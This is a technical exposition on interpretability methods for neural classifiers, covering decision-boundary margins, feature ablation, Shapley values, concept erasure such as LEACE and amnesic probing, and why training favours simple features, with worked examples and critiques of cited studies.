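The distance to the boundary is clearly shortest along the informative direction. The margins in the noise directions are finite because a finite set of examples always leaves some accidental weight on noise. In a single step of training, every example adds the same amount to the weight along u₁, while the noise contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. With 10,000 examples and an informative coordinate of 2.5 or −2.5, the weights would be 25,000 along u₁ and typically about 100 along each noise direction. The table also shows that margins are comparable only between subspaces of similar size,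 since a search over 99 directions has more ways to reach the boundary than a search over three.

The random subspace is more of a problem for the method. For a linear classifier with weight vector w in D dimensions, the squared lengths of w's projections onto D random orthogonal directions add up to ||w||². Each projection therefore has a squared length of ||w||²/D on average, and the projection onto a subspace spanned by S of the directions has an average squared length of ||w||²·S/D. That projection is about √(S/D) times as long as w, so the margin in the subspace is about √(D/S) times the ordinary margin. With D = 100 and S = 3, the factor is 5.8. The logistic regression's factor was 12.08/2.49 = 4.9, which is close for a single random draw. The paper gives the inverse, √(S/D), which can't be right because restricting the search can't bring the boundary closer.

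Every random subspace of a given size therefore has roughly the same margin. Someone who measured distances along randomly chosen directions would conclude that they all matter about equally, even though only one direction carries information.

The reported distance of about 2.5 to the boundary along u₁ doesn't fit the paper's description of the data, which puts the two classes at +5 and −5 along u₁. A boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from each class. The supplement and Modas's thesis repeat the description, but the classes were most likely at +2.5 and −2.5. The logistic regression supports this. Its weight vector on the noise is 6.5% as long as its weight along u₁ (2.49/38.3), so noise with a standard deviation of 1 should spread the middle 90% of its margins along u₁ over a range of about 0.21. The reported range, 2.39 to 2.60, has the same width, so the distances seem to be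 on the right scale.

### Coarse and fine detail in images

Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative for images, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins in the low frequencies and large margins in the high ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the margins were fairly even across frequencies.

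To test whether this pattern comes from the data or from the network's design, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The margins for MNIST and ImageNet swapped too, though not exactly. Accuracy hardly changed on MNIST but fell from 76% to 68% on ImageNet, where they also cut the training short. The data therefore determine most of the pattern, but the network's design may also contribute.

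A further experiment removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these images had much larger margins in the high frequencies, but it classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network classified only 27% of the filtered images correctly, because it had come to depend on fine detail that another network of the same design could almost do without.

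Small margins can also disappear and return during training. A network trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency images classified 57% of the high-frequency ones correctly. After further training on only the low-frequency images, its margins along high-frequency features grew and its accuracy on high-frequency images fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Training on the mixture again raised that accuracy to 59% and restored most of the boundary.

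A feature can still be informative when the margin along it is large. On MNIST, a network trained on digits without their low frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy, so the high frequencies contain nearly all the information needed to tell digits apart. A network of the same design trained on the full images classified only 16% of these filtered digits correctly. The distance to the boundary therefore measures how much the classifier uses a feature, which can be much less than the feature's statistical link to the class would allow.

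Four referees reviewed *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* for NeurIPS 2020. One regretted that the tests on real images covered only frequencies. Another doubted that informative features cause small margins, and asked whether *DeepFool*'s error might depend on how informative a direction is. The authors' reply mostly settled this referee's first doubt, but left some concerns about other explanations unresolved.

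The swapping experiment is good evidence that the data shape the margins, since it changes the data and little else. The filtering experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it removes all high-frequency variation, not only the variation linked to the class. A network may ignore a direction because the training data never varied along it, rather than because the direction is unrelated to the class. Only the synthetic data, which varied a lot along the noise directions, separate these two explanations.

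### Small changes to the training data

The distance along a feature can change abruptly. In another synthetic dataset, either of two features was enough to separate the classes. The first was +ε in one class and −ε in the other. The second alternated between classes, with positive examples at multiples of 20 and negative examples halfway between them. When ε was below 0.2, the network relied almost entirely on the second feature, and its boundary followed the alternating pattern. When ε was above 0.5, it used the first feature instead, and its boundary was nearly flat. The network classified every test point correctly in both cases, so the switch could not be detected from test accuracy.

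Adversarial training has a similar effect on real images. This method trains a network on images altered slightly in the way most likely to mislead it, so that it learns to resist such changes. The margins grew most in the high frequencies, even though the alterations were almost entirely in the low frequencies. For CIFAR-10, the resulting network largely ignored fine detail that ordinary networks use, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93% to 83%.

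Even a few examples can move the boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 network, shifted 100 training images just far enough to change their predicted class, and trained the network a little further with the original labels. The boundary moved far from these images in the directions of the shifts, but changed much less around 1,000 others. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. A margin along a feature therefore describes the classifier near one example, and an average over examples can hide large differences between them.

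### The shape of the boundary around an image

Unlike the methods above, which choose directions first and then measure distances along them, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, find directions by searching for the shortest distances. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they look for the smallest change that alters the class, then repeatedly for the smallest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they have about 50 directions. They also use a binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within each subspace that these changes span.

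The boundary was close in all of these directions. The distance grew slowly with each new direction, and most of the growth came in the first few. Between the chosen directions it usually changed smoothly, but in occasional places the boundary was much further away. Paiton and colleagues conclude that misleading images fill large connected regions rather than being isolated points near an ordinary image.

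A linear classifier could not produce this result. With ten classes, nine hyperplanes separate an image's class from the others. Ignoring limits on pixel values, the shortest steps to these hyperplanes span at most nine dimensions, and moving orthogonally to all of those steps never reaches a boundary. Fifty close directions therefore mean that the boundary bends. They also mean that a short distance along one direction does not make that direction special, because the distances along many others may be nearly as short.

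Paiton and colleagues also computed the boundary's curvature at each boundary point they examined, in every direction along the boundary. Curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant, and the difference was larger in the directions where the boundary was close than in random directions.

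The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that this is because the boundary follows the positions of the training examples, which adversarial training changes and a different architecture does not. But the comparison also favours this conclusion, because the two architectures were similar (both were residual networks), while one of the two training methods, adversarial training, is designed to push the boundary away.

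The distances are also subject to a selection effect. Paiton and colleagues counted a boundary crossing only if the image at that point had pixels within the allowed range of brightness. At least 40% of the random directions met this condition for the ordinary network, and at least 60% did for the adversarially trained one. The averages leave out the other directions, in which the boundary was too far away to reach with a valid image.

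### Reading importance from the direction of the boundary

One can find the nearest point on the boundary and compute the boundary's normal there, instead of measuring one distance per feature. This normal is the gradient of the score at that point, and it has the same role as w does for a flat boundary.

The normal at the nearest boundary point can differ a lot from the gradient at the example. For the input (3, 0.5), the nearest boundary point is (2.08, −0.42), where the second hidden unit is off and the normal is proportional to (1, 1). The normal therefore makes the two features equally important, whereas the gradient at the input, (3, 11), makes x₂ almost four times as important as x₁. The separate distances, 3.17 along x₁ and 1.83 along x₂, put the ratio between these two. The normal is the best guide to small changes near the boundary, but it can miss the effect of larger ones. With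 the score 1 − x₂ − x₁²/4, the boundary point nearest to (0, 0) is (0, 1), where the normal has no x₁ component, even though moving 2 units along x₁ from (0, 0) also reaches the boundary.

For images, a normal vector with one component per pixel is hard to interpret. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, therefore describe the boundary using attributes that a user has labelled, such as whether a person is smiling. They argue that explanations should depend only on the boundary, not on the classifier's probabilities. For example, someone who is refused a mortgage wants to know what would have changed the decision, not what would have lowered their estimated risk from 0.62 to 0.61.

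Their method needs a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. These numbers form a latent space separate from the classifier's own. For each attribute, a probe supplies a direction in this space. The method then has three steps:

1. Draw lines from the example to the nearest training examples of the opposite class, find where each line crosses the boundary, and keep the closest crossing.
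2. Generate new points around this crossing by moving along the attribute directions, and let the classifier label their reconstructions.
3. Fit a linear classifier to these labels, with the standardised attributes as inputs. Its weights are the importances.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of flowers. A flower belonged to class A if the sum of its petal length, petal width and colour was less than about 1.5 and the sum of its petal length, petal width and sepal length was more than about 1.2. Colour therefore matters near one part of the boundary and sepal length near the other, while sepal width never matters. They report that the method recovered the correct weights with high accuracy. They also applied it to photographs of celebrities and found that blurriness and open mouths influenced classifications that should not have depended on them.

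The method has two weaknesses. First, the attribute directions are the weight vectors of probes, so a step along one may also change other attributes, for the same reason that a normal can differ from a translation. Second, the classifier receives only reconstructions. If the classifier relies on fine detail that the autoencoder discards, the method cannot detect that detail's importance. Vlassopoulos and colleagues reduce this risk by training the autoencoder to preserve the classifier's outputs.

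### Regions with a guarantee

Finding a crossing by search doesn't prove that there is no closer one. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, instead look for a region in which the class provably stays the same. A space explanation of a class is a logical formula about the inputs, and the network assigns that class to every input that satisfies the formula.

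In the small network, "x₁ + x₂ > 5/3" is a space explanation of the positive class. If it holds, the first hidden unit contributes more than 5 and the second contributes at least zero, so the score is positive. A lower x₁ still gives the positive class if x₂ is high enough. Earlier methods with guarantees could not express this trade-off because they gave each feature its own interval, such as x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.5.

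To find a formula, Labbaf and colleagues write two statements. The first gives the exact input values of an example, and the second describes the network and specifies an output class different from the example's. A solver proves that the two contradict each other. From the proof it extracts a third statement, called a Craig interpolant, which follows from the first, contradicts the second and involves only the inputs. The interpolant is true of the example and usually of many other inputs, all of which the network must put in the same class.

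These regions give lower bounds on the margins, while a search gives upper bounds. From (3, 0.5), the region x₁ + x₂ > 5/3 extends 1.83 units along either feature, so neither margin can be smaller than that. *DeepFool* gives upper bounds of 3.17 along x₁ and 1.83 along x₂. The margin along x₂ is therefore 1.83, and the margin along x₁ is between 1.83 and 3.17.

The guarantees come as long formulas that are hard to read, and the method scales poorly. For a network that predicts heart attacks from 13 measurements, a typical formula had 51 inequalities and took 0.04 seconds to compute. Full simplification reduced one type of formula to about four inequalities but took 17 seconds per patient. For a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, the formulas had at least 209 inequalities, and full simplification did not finish within the two hours allowed for 50 images. Running time also rose steeply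 with the number of layers.

Proving that a relation holds in a network does not prove that it holds in the world. One formula links a high risk of heart attack to greater age and lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues cite this as a relation that resembles real life, although doctors usually worry about high blood pressure. The formula may still correctly describe the network, which learned from only 303 patients.

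### The choice of directions and crossings that never occur

The distance along a feature depends on which directions are chosen as features. In the running example, the distances are 6.67 and 5 along the two coordinates. Along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which describe the same plane equally well, one distance is 4 and the other is infinite. Modas shows the same problem in trained networks. When he used random directions instead of frequencies, the differences between the margins on MNIST disappeared. He concedes that frequencies are not perfectly aligned with what networks use, and that a better set of directions is hard to find without already knowing the features. Distances can therefore rank candidate features, but they are a poor way to discover them.

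The point where changing one feature reaches the boundary may also be one that no real input produces. If the coordinates in the running example are rectifier outputs, they cannot be negative. Reaching the boundary from (3, 4) requires lowering feature 1 by 6.67 or feature 2 by 5, which would give impossible activations of −3.67 and −1 respectively. Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the score only from 20 to 11, and setting feature 2 to zero lowers it only to 4, so neither feature can change the class alone.

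Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ignore the limits on pixel values because they want to describe the boundary, not produce plausible images. Paiton and colleagues enforce the limits, but an image with valid pixels can still look unlike any real photograph. Vlassopoulos and colleagues stay closest to real data by searching only between existing examples.

Restricting the distances to real data can reverse a conclusion. In the standard example of a suppressor variable, with the score x₁ − x₂, the boundary is 1 unit away from the case (3, 2) along either feature, so both seem equally important. But the points where these changes reach the boundary, (2, 2) and (3, 3), are not among the example's four cases. If only real cases count, changing x₁ from 3 to 1 leads to the negative case (1, 2), while no change to x₂ alone leads to another case. The suppressor, x₂, then has no importance, which agrees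 with the pattern.

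## Importance as what changes when the feature is removed

A more direct test of whether a feature matters is to remove it, which researchers call ablation. Ablation replaces the feature's value with one that does not depend on the input. The feature's importance is then the resulting change in the score, the predicted class, or the accuracy over many examples.

### What to put in the feature's place

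A unit always has some activation, so removing a feature means choosing a replacement. The usual choices are zero, the feature's average, or its value in another example picked at random, which is called resampling. The table applies them to feature 2 of the running example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the same four examples as before:

| Latent point | Class | Score | Feature 2 at zero | Feature 2 at its average, 4 | Feature 2 resampled |
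|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | Positive | 20 | 4 | 20 | 20, 48, 4 or 8 |
| (0, 11) | Positive | 39 | −5 | 11 | 11, 39, −5 or −1 |
| (1, 0) | Negative | −2 | −2 | 14 | 14, 42, −2 or 2 |
| (0, 1) | Negative | −1 | −5 | 11 | 11, 39, −5 or −1 |

The intact classifier gets all four right. Without feature 2 its accuracy is 75%, 50% or (on average) 56%, depending on the replacement.

Replacing h_i with r_i lowers the score by w_i(h_i − r_i), which is the contribution of feature i measured relative to r_i. Ablating a single feature of a linear classifier therefore adds only information about how that change in score affects the classifier's decisions. Ablation can provide more information when several features are removed at once, or when the removed unit is in an earlier layer and the later layers respond non-linearly.

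If the feature is a direction u of length one, one can project it out:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

This lowers the score by (u·h)(w·u), so removing a direction at right angles to w never changes a decision.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting channels to their averages did more damage to networks trained on CIFAR-10 than setting them to zero. They don't explain why, but a possible reason is that a rectifier often outputs exactly zero and may rarely output its average.

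Some applied work judges the effect of removing a feature by eye instead of measuring it. In *Self-Supervised Distillation of Legacy Rule-Based Methods for Enhanced EEG-Based Decision-Making*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) set each of several latent coordinates of a brain-signal classifier to zero and judged from two-dimensional plots how far the predicted classes mixed. They recomputed the plot's axes each time, so the plot could change even where the decisions did not. Counting the changed decisions would have been a better test.

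### Activations that no input produces

Ablation can create combinations of activations that never occur otherwise. In the standard example of a suppressor variable, x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and the score is x₁ − x₂. Resampling x₂ can turn (3, 2) into (3, −2), which no input produces. The later layers of a deep network may handle such a point badly, and accuracy then falls because the activations are unusual, whether or not the feature carried useful information.

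One remedy is to resample x₂ only from cases with the same value of x₁. In the example's four cases, each value of x₁ occurs with only one value of x₂, so resampling leaves x₂ unchanged and the suppressor gets no importance, just as when only real cases counted for the distance to the boundary. But this remedy brings the data's correlations back into the measure, so it no longer tests what the hyperplane uses.

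### Relying on a feature and needing it

The other remedy is to train the classifier again without the feature. This shows whether any hyperplane can separate the classes well without it, whereas ablation alone shows whether this particular hyperplane relies on it. In the suppressor example, the old classifier gets two of the four cases right without x₂, and a new one trained on x₁ alone gets three.

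Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the effect of removing pixels with and without retraining the network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. When they trained new networks on altered photographs, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

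ROAR ("remove and retrain") compares ways of ranking pixels by importance. It removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains five new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly as more pixels are removed. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

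Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the class. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only retraining exposes the bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, which makes the 12 useless ones suppressor variables. The fitted model probably used them to cancel noise, so the fall without retraining correctly reflected its reliance on them.

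A good ROAR score is also weak evidence that a ranking describes the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs without using a network to choose the pixels. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one solid rectangle. Blurring a ranking makes the removed areas more solid and cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Latent coordinates have no such spatial layout, so this bias may not carry over to them. The general problem does, because refitting measures what information remains in the data without using the original network.

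Another way to test importance is to remove individual weights and retrain the network. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, use "neuron" to mean one weight. They ranked all weights in three image networks by size, set a tenth of them at a time to zero, and trained the rest for another 20 epochs (passes through the data). The networks recovered unless the largest tenth was removed. Within that tenth, the lasting damage in the two larger networks came mainly from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The size of the damage is unclear, because Chen and colleagues report accuracy 10–20% below normal in the abstract but a collapse to chance on CIFAR-10 in the results. They don't estimate random variation, and they concede that removing the largest weights may simply leave the network with too little capacity.

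### Redundant features and the Shapley value

Removing one feature at a time can make two features look unimportant to a decision when either one alone is enough to produce it. With w = (1, 1) and b = −1, the example h = (2, 2) has a score of 3 and is classified as positive. Setting either feature to zero lowers the score to 1, so the example stays positive. Setting both to zero lowers it to −1, and the class changes.

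The Shapley value, which came up earlier as a way to divide a score, can divide the decision instead. Let v(S) be 1 if the example is positive when only the features in S are present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders:

- If feature 1 comes first, it raises v from 0 to 1, and feature 2 then adds nothing.
- If feature 2 comes first, it raises v from 0 to 1, and feature 1 adds nothing.

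Each feature therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = ½. If we divide the score instead of the decision, each feature gets 2 in either order, the same as when it is removed alone, so the redundancy shows up only in the decision.

The Shapley value is also limited, because it is the same whether either feature is enough to make the example positive or both are necessary. If b is −3 instead of −1, the example's score is 1, and it is positive only when both features are present. Whichever feature is added second now gets all the credit, so each feature again averages ½. Removing one feature at a time distinguishes the two cases, because it changes the class only when both features are necessary. The Shapley value also shrinks as more features duplicate each other. If ten features could each decide the class alone, each gets a tenth.

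Ghorbani and Zou apply the idea to the units of a network in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). They define v(S) as a measure of performance, such as accuracy, when only the units in S are working. Exact calculation is infeasible because even 20 units have over a million subsets, so they sample random orders and take more samples for units whose rank is still uncertain. They report that removing the 30 channels with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also used the method to look for units responsible for predictions biased against minorities. However, most of the orders require testing networks with a large share of their units missing, so the objection about unrealistic activations is stronger here than for single removals.

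### Do units that respond to one class matter more?

It seems natural that a unit which responds mainly to one class should matter more to the classifier than one which responds to everything. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablation. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for other animals has a selectivity of 0.5.

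Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network trained on MNIST and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relation. The researchers warned that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

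Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed one unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. With 365 classes, losing 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity predicts the overall damage from removing it poorly, but found that it predicts the damage to the worst-affected class fairly well.

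Later results only partly support the reply. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) found that a unit's selectivity correlated only weakly (magnitude about 0.22) with the largest drop in accuracy for any class when the unit was removed, and that removing many selective units had little effect. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting such units lowered accuracy for their own category and raised it for the others, which would explain why overall accuracy barely changes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that, in a general-purpose audio model, removing 26 units shared by classical music and jazz affected classification more than removing random units, and raised accuracy for country and pop.

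Redundancy could also explain the weak results. If five units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a study that removed several units together found selectivity mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation by adding a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. This tests whether a good network needs selective units at all, much as refitting tests whether a good hyperplane needs a feature. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero while losing about 2%. In another network, trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%.

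These experiments left out the output layer, which has to be selective. The layers just before it also seem to differ from the rest. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, ablated units in a ResNet-50. Removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle parts of the network, but more in the last part. Selective units therefore probably do matter more to the hyperplane in the last latent space, although this isn't true for most of the network.

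### Perturbing a model of the network

In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2022) shift features slightly instead of removing them, and measure the response in a statistical model of the latent spaces. To build the model, they reduce the activations of several hidden layers to two or three features per layer and divide each feature's range into intervals. The model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that give the chance that a feature falls in each interval, given the intervals of the features in the previous layer.

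To measure a feature's importance, they:

1. compute the probability of every training example under the Bayesian network,
2. move the feature to a neighbouring interval in every example,
3. compute the probabilities again and the distance d between the two lists,
4. turn the distances into weights that add up to 1, with e^d divided by the sum of e^d over all features.

The last step makes the result depend heavily on the distance measure. In an example with six features, a distance based on correlation ranges from 0.142 to 0.448, and the weights are between 0.14 and 0.19. With the sum of absolute differences, which ranges from 150 to 360 for the same features, a different feature ranks first and gets practically all the weight. With the mean squared error, every distance is close to zero, and each of the six features gets about one sixth of the weight.

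A more basic problem is that the calculation does not use the classifier's decision. Alshareef and colleagues concede that their scheme does not relate the latent features to the network's decisions. In their experiments, the Bayesian network covers only hidden layers, so replacing the weights of the final hyperplane would leave every importance unchanged. The shifts do not pass through the neural network either. The probability tables of the third layer depend only on the recorded intervals of the second and third layers, so shifting a feature in the first layer had no effect on them, which surprised Alshareef and colleagues. The method measures how unusual an example becomes when a feature changes. That may be useful for spotting manipulated inputs, and the distances registered most of the attacks that Alshareef and colleagues tried.

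### Erasing a property that a probe can read

A property such as grammatical number usually involves many units, so removing it means removing directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out* (2020). One trains a linear probe to predict the property and projects out its weight vector v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v/||v||²

Once the direction a linear probe uses is removed, that probe can no longer predict the feature, but a newly trained probe may find another direction that works. The method repeats the training and removal until no linear probe does better than guessing.

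The suppressor example shows what this can cost. A probe for the class has the weights (1, −1). Projecting them out moves all four cases onto the line x₁ = x₂:

| Case | Class | After one projection | After two projections | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | Positive | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (−1, −2) | Positive | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) |
| (1, 2) | Negative | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
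| (−3, −2) | Negative | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) |

After the first projection, a threshold at 2 still classifies three of the four cases correctly. The second projection removes the rest of the class information, but it also removes all information about d, which was unrelated to the class.

The last column of the table comes from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which erases a property in one step, with a formula instead of repeated training. For a yes-or-no property, let a be the difference between the average activations with and without it, and μ the overall average. LEACE computes

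h′ = h − (v·(h − μ))a

where v is proportional to Σ⁻¹a (Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations), scaled so that v·a = 1. It thus reads off the amount of the property with a weight vector and subtracts it along the pattern. Here a is (2, 0) and v is (½, −½), so the formula subtracts x₁ − x₂ from x₁. Both coordinates then equal d, and the class is gone.

After LEACE, examples with and without the property have the same average activations. A linear probe trained with any of the usual convex losses then does no better than one that gives every example the same score, because a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score, and both groups now have the same average score. Among all edits of this linear form that equalize the averages, LEACE changes the activations least on average. In the example, the mean squared change is 1, compared with 9 for the two projections.

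LEACE's guarantee covers only training loss, so a hand-picked threshold can still beat chance. It also doesn't cover non-linear probes. In XOR, for example, the two classes already have equal averages, so LEACE changes nothing, and a later layer with rectifiers can still compute the class.

### From erasure to importance

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used erasure to measure importance in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and checked how much worse its guesses became. Removing information about parts of speech made the guesses much worse. Removing markers of where phrases begin or end hardly affected them, although a probe could read these markers well. Across properties, how accurately a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it affected the guesses.

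A drop in performance after erasure has at least two other possible causes, and Elazar and colleagues controlled for both. Removing many dimensions may hurt performance regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. For some properties, the projection removed most of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was also very damaging. The erasure may also have destroyed other information, so they supplied the correct value of the property again, retrained the later part of the model, and tested whether performance recovered.

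The second control can fail when features are correlated. In the earlier network with one coordinate for neckties and one for beards, 80% of people with a necktie have a beard, compared with 20% of the others. If half of all people wear a necktie, LEACE sets the necktie coordinate to ½ for everyone, lowers the beard coordinate by 0.3 for people with a necktie, and raises it by 0.3 for those without. This changes the scores of a beard classifier with weights (0, 1), which gives neckties no weight. If the classifier is then retrained with the necktie information supplied, it can undo the shift exactly, and its recovery would wrongly suggest that the original classifier had used neckties.

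It therefore helps to measure how an erasure changes the activations before interpreting its effect on the output. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) propose two measures in *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?*. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity (here unrelated to classes) is how little it changes other properties. They estimate both with separately trained probes and combine them in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.6.

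Every method in the comparison traded some selectivity for completeness. Non-linear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones on the measure combining the two, and the more complete and reliable methods had a greater effect on the model's behaviour. A small effect after linear erasure may therefore mean that the property survived in a form the erasure did not remove. But the measures depend on probes, so they can detect damage only to labelled properties.

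## Why training gives some features more weight than others

A probe can often detect a feature that the network's output hardly depends on, as Elazar and colleagues found for the markers of phrase boundaries. One reason is that when several features each separate the classes, many hyperplanes classify every training example correctly. The one that training chooses determines how much each feature counts.

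### The hyperplane with the widest margin

Classifiers usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. With two classes, the loss of an example is typically log(1 + e^(−y·score)), where the label y is 1 or −1. If a hyperplane separates the training examples, making w longer always lowers this loss, so w grows without limit and only its direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a linear classifier this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin hyperplane, the one an SVM finds.

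Each training example changes the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(y·score)), where y is the example's label, +1 or −1. This quantity shrinks quickly as y·score grows, so an example where the product is 10 changes the weights about 22,000 times as much as one where it is 20. In the long run, the examples closest to the boundary therefore determine its direction.

Suppose that two features both predict the class perfectly, the first with values of ±10 and the second with values of ±1. The positive examples are then at (10, 1) and the negative ones at (−10, −1), and all of these weight vectors separate them:

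| Direction of the weight vector | Margin | Share of the score from feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 100% |
| (10, 1) | 10.05 | 99% |
| (1, 1) | 7.78 | 91% |
| (1, 10) | 1.99 | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0% |

Suppose two features have the values 10 and 1 in every positive example, and −10 and −1 in every negative one. The margin is widest when their weights are proportional to 10 and 1. Scaled so that a positive example has a score of 1, the weights are 10/101 and 1/101, and the first feature supplies 10 · 10/101 = 100/101 of the score. Measuring contributions from the average input or the nearest boundary point instead of zero would give the same result, because both are zero here. A feature's size affects both its weight and its value, so a ratio of 10 to 1 in size becomes 100 to 1 in contribution. If the features were standardised before training, each would supply half of the score.

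A probe could read the class from the second feature in this latent space without error. When the first feature is missing, the second can determine the class, since (0, 1) has a positive score of 1/101. But whenever the two features indicate different classes, the first determines the result. For example, the point (−10, 1) has a negative score of −99/101.

The theorem has several limits. The direction approaches its final value very slowly. Its error shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the error can require increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million. The result also depends on the training method. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In the example, it would therefore change both weights equally. Starting from zero, the weights would move along (1, 1), which gives the first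 feature 91% of the score instead of 99%. Soudry and colleagues also saw Adam converge to a different hyperplane in a simulation. For a deep network, the theorem applies directly to the last layer only if the earlier layers stop changing.

### A preference for simple features

In a real network the earlier layers also learn, which affects whether a feature reaches the last latent space at ±10 or at ±1. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using data in which they controlled each feature's complexity. They define complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs if it uses only that feature. A feature that is positive in one class and negative in the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

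Their main dataset had 50 features, one simple and 49 complex ones with five bands each, and each feature determined the class on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the features' values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together didn't affect performance and barely changed the network's scores. The same happened with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

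The result was the same for images. Each picture showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four common image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use.

The preference can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple feature could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right.

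The first step of training helps explain why some features get more weight. If the weights of a linear score start at zero, each weight first moves in proportion to the average of label times feature. This average is 1 for a simple feature that equals the label, and 0 for a three-band feature that is 0 in the positive class and equally often 1 and −1 in the negative class. Hidden units with small random weights behave similarly if the input contains many other features, because the three-band feature then has little effect on whether a unit is active. Shah and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the simple feature soon become roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band feature, where d is the number of inputs. Their proof covers a fixed number of early steps, so it does not rule out that the network uses the three-band feature later.

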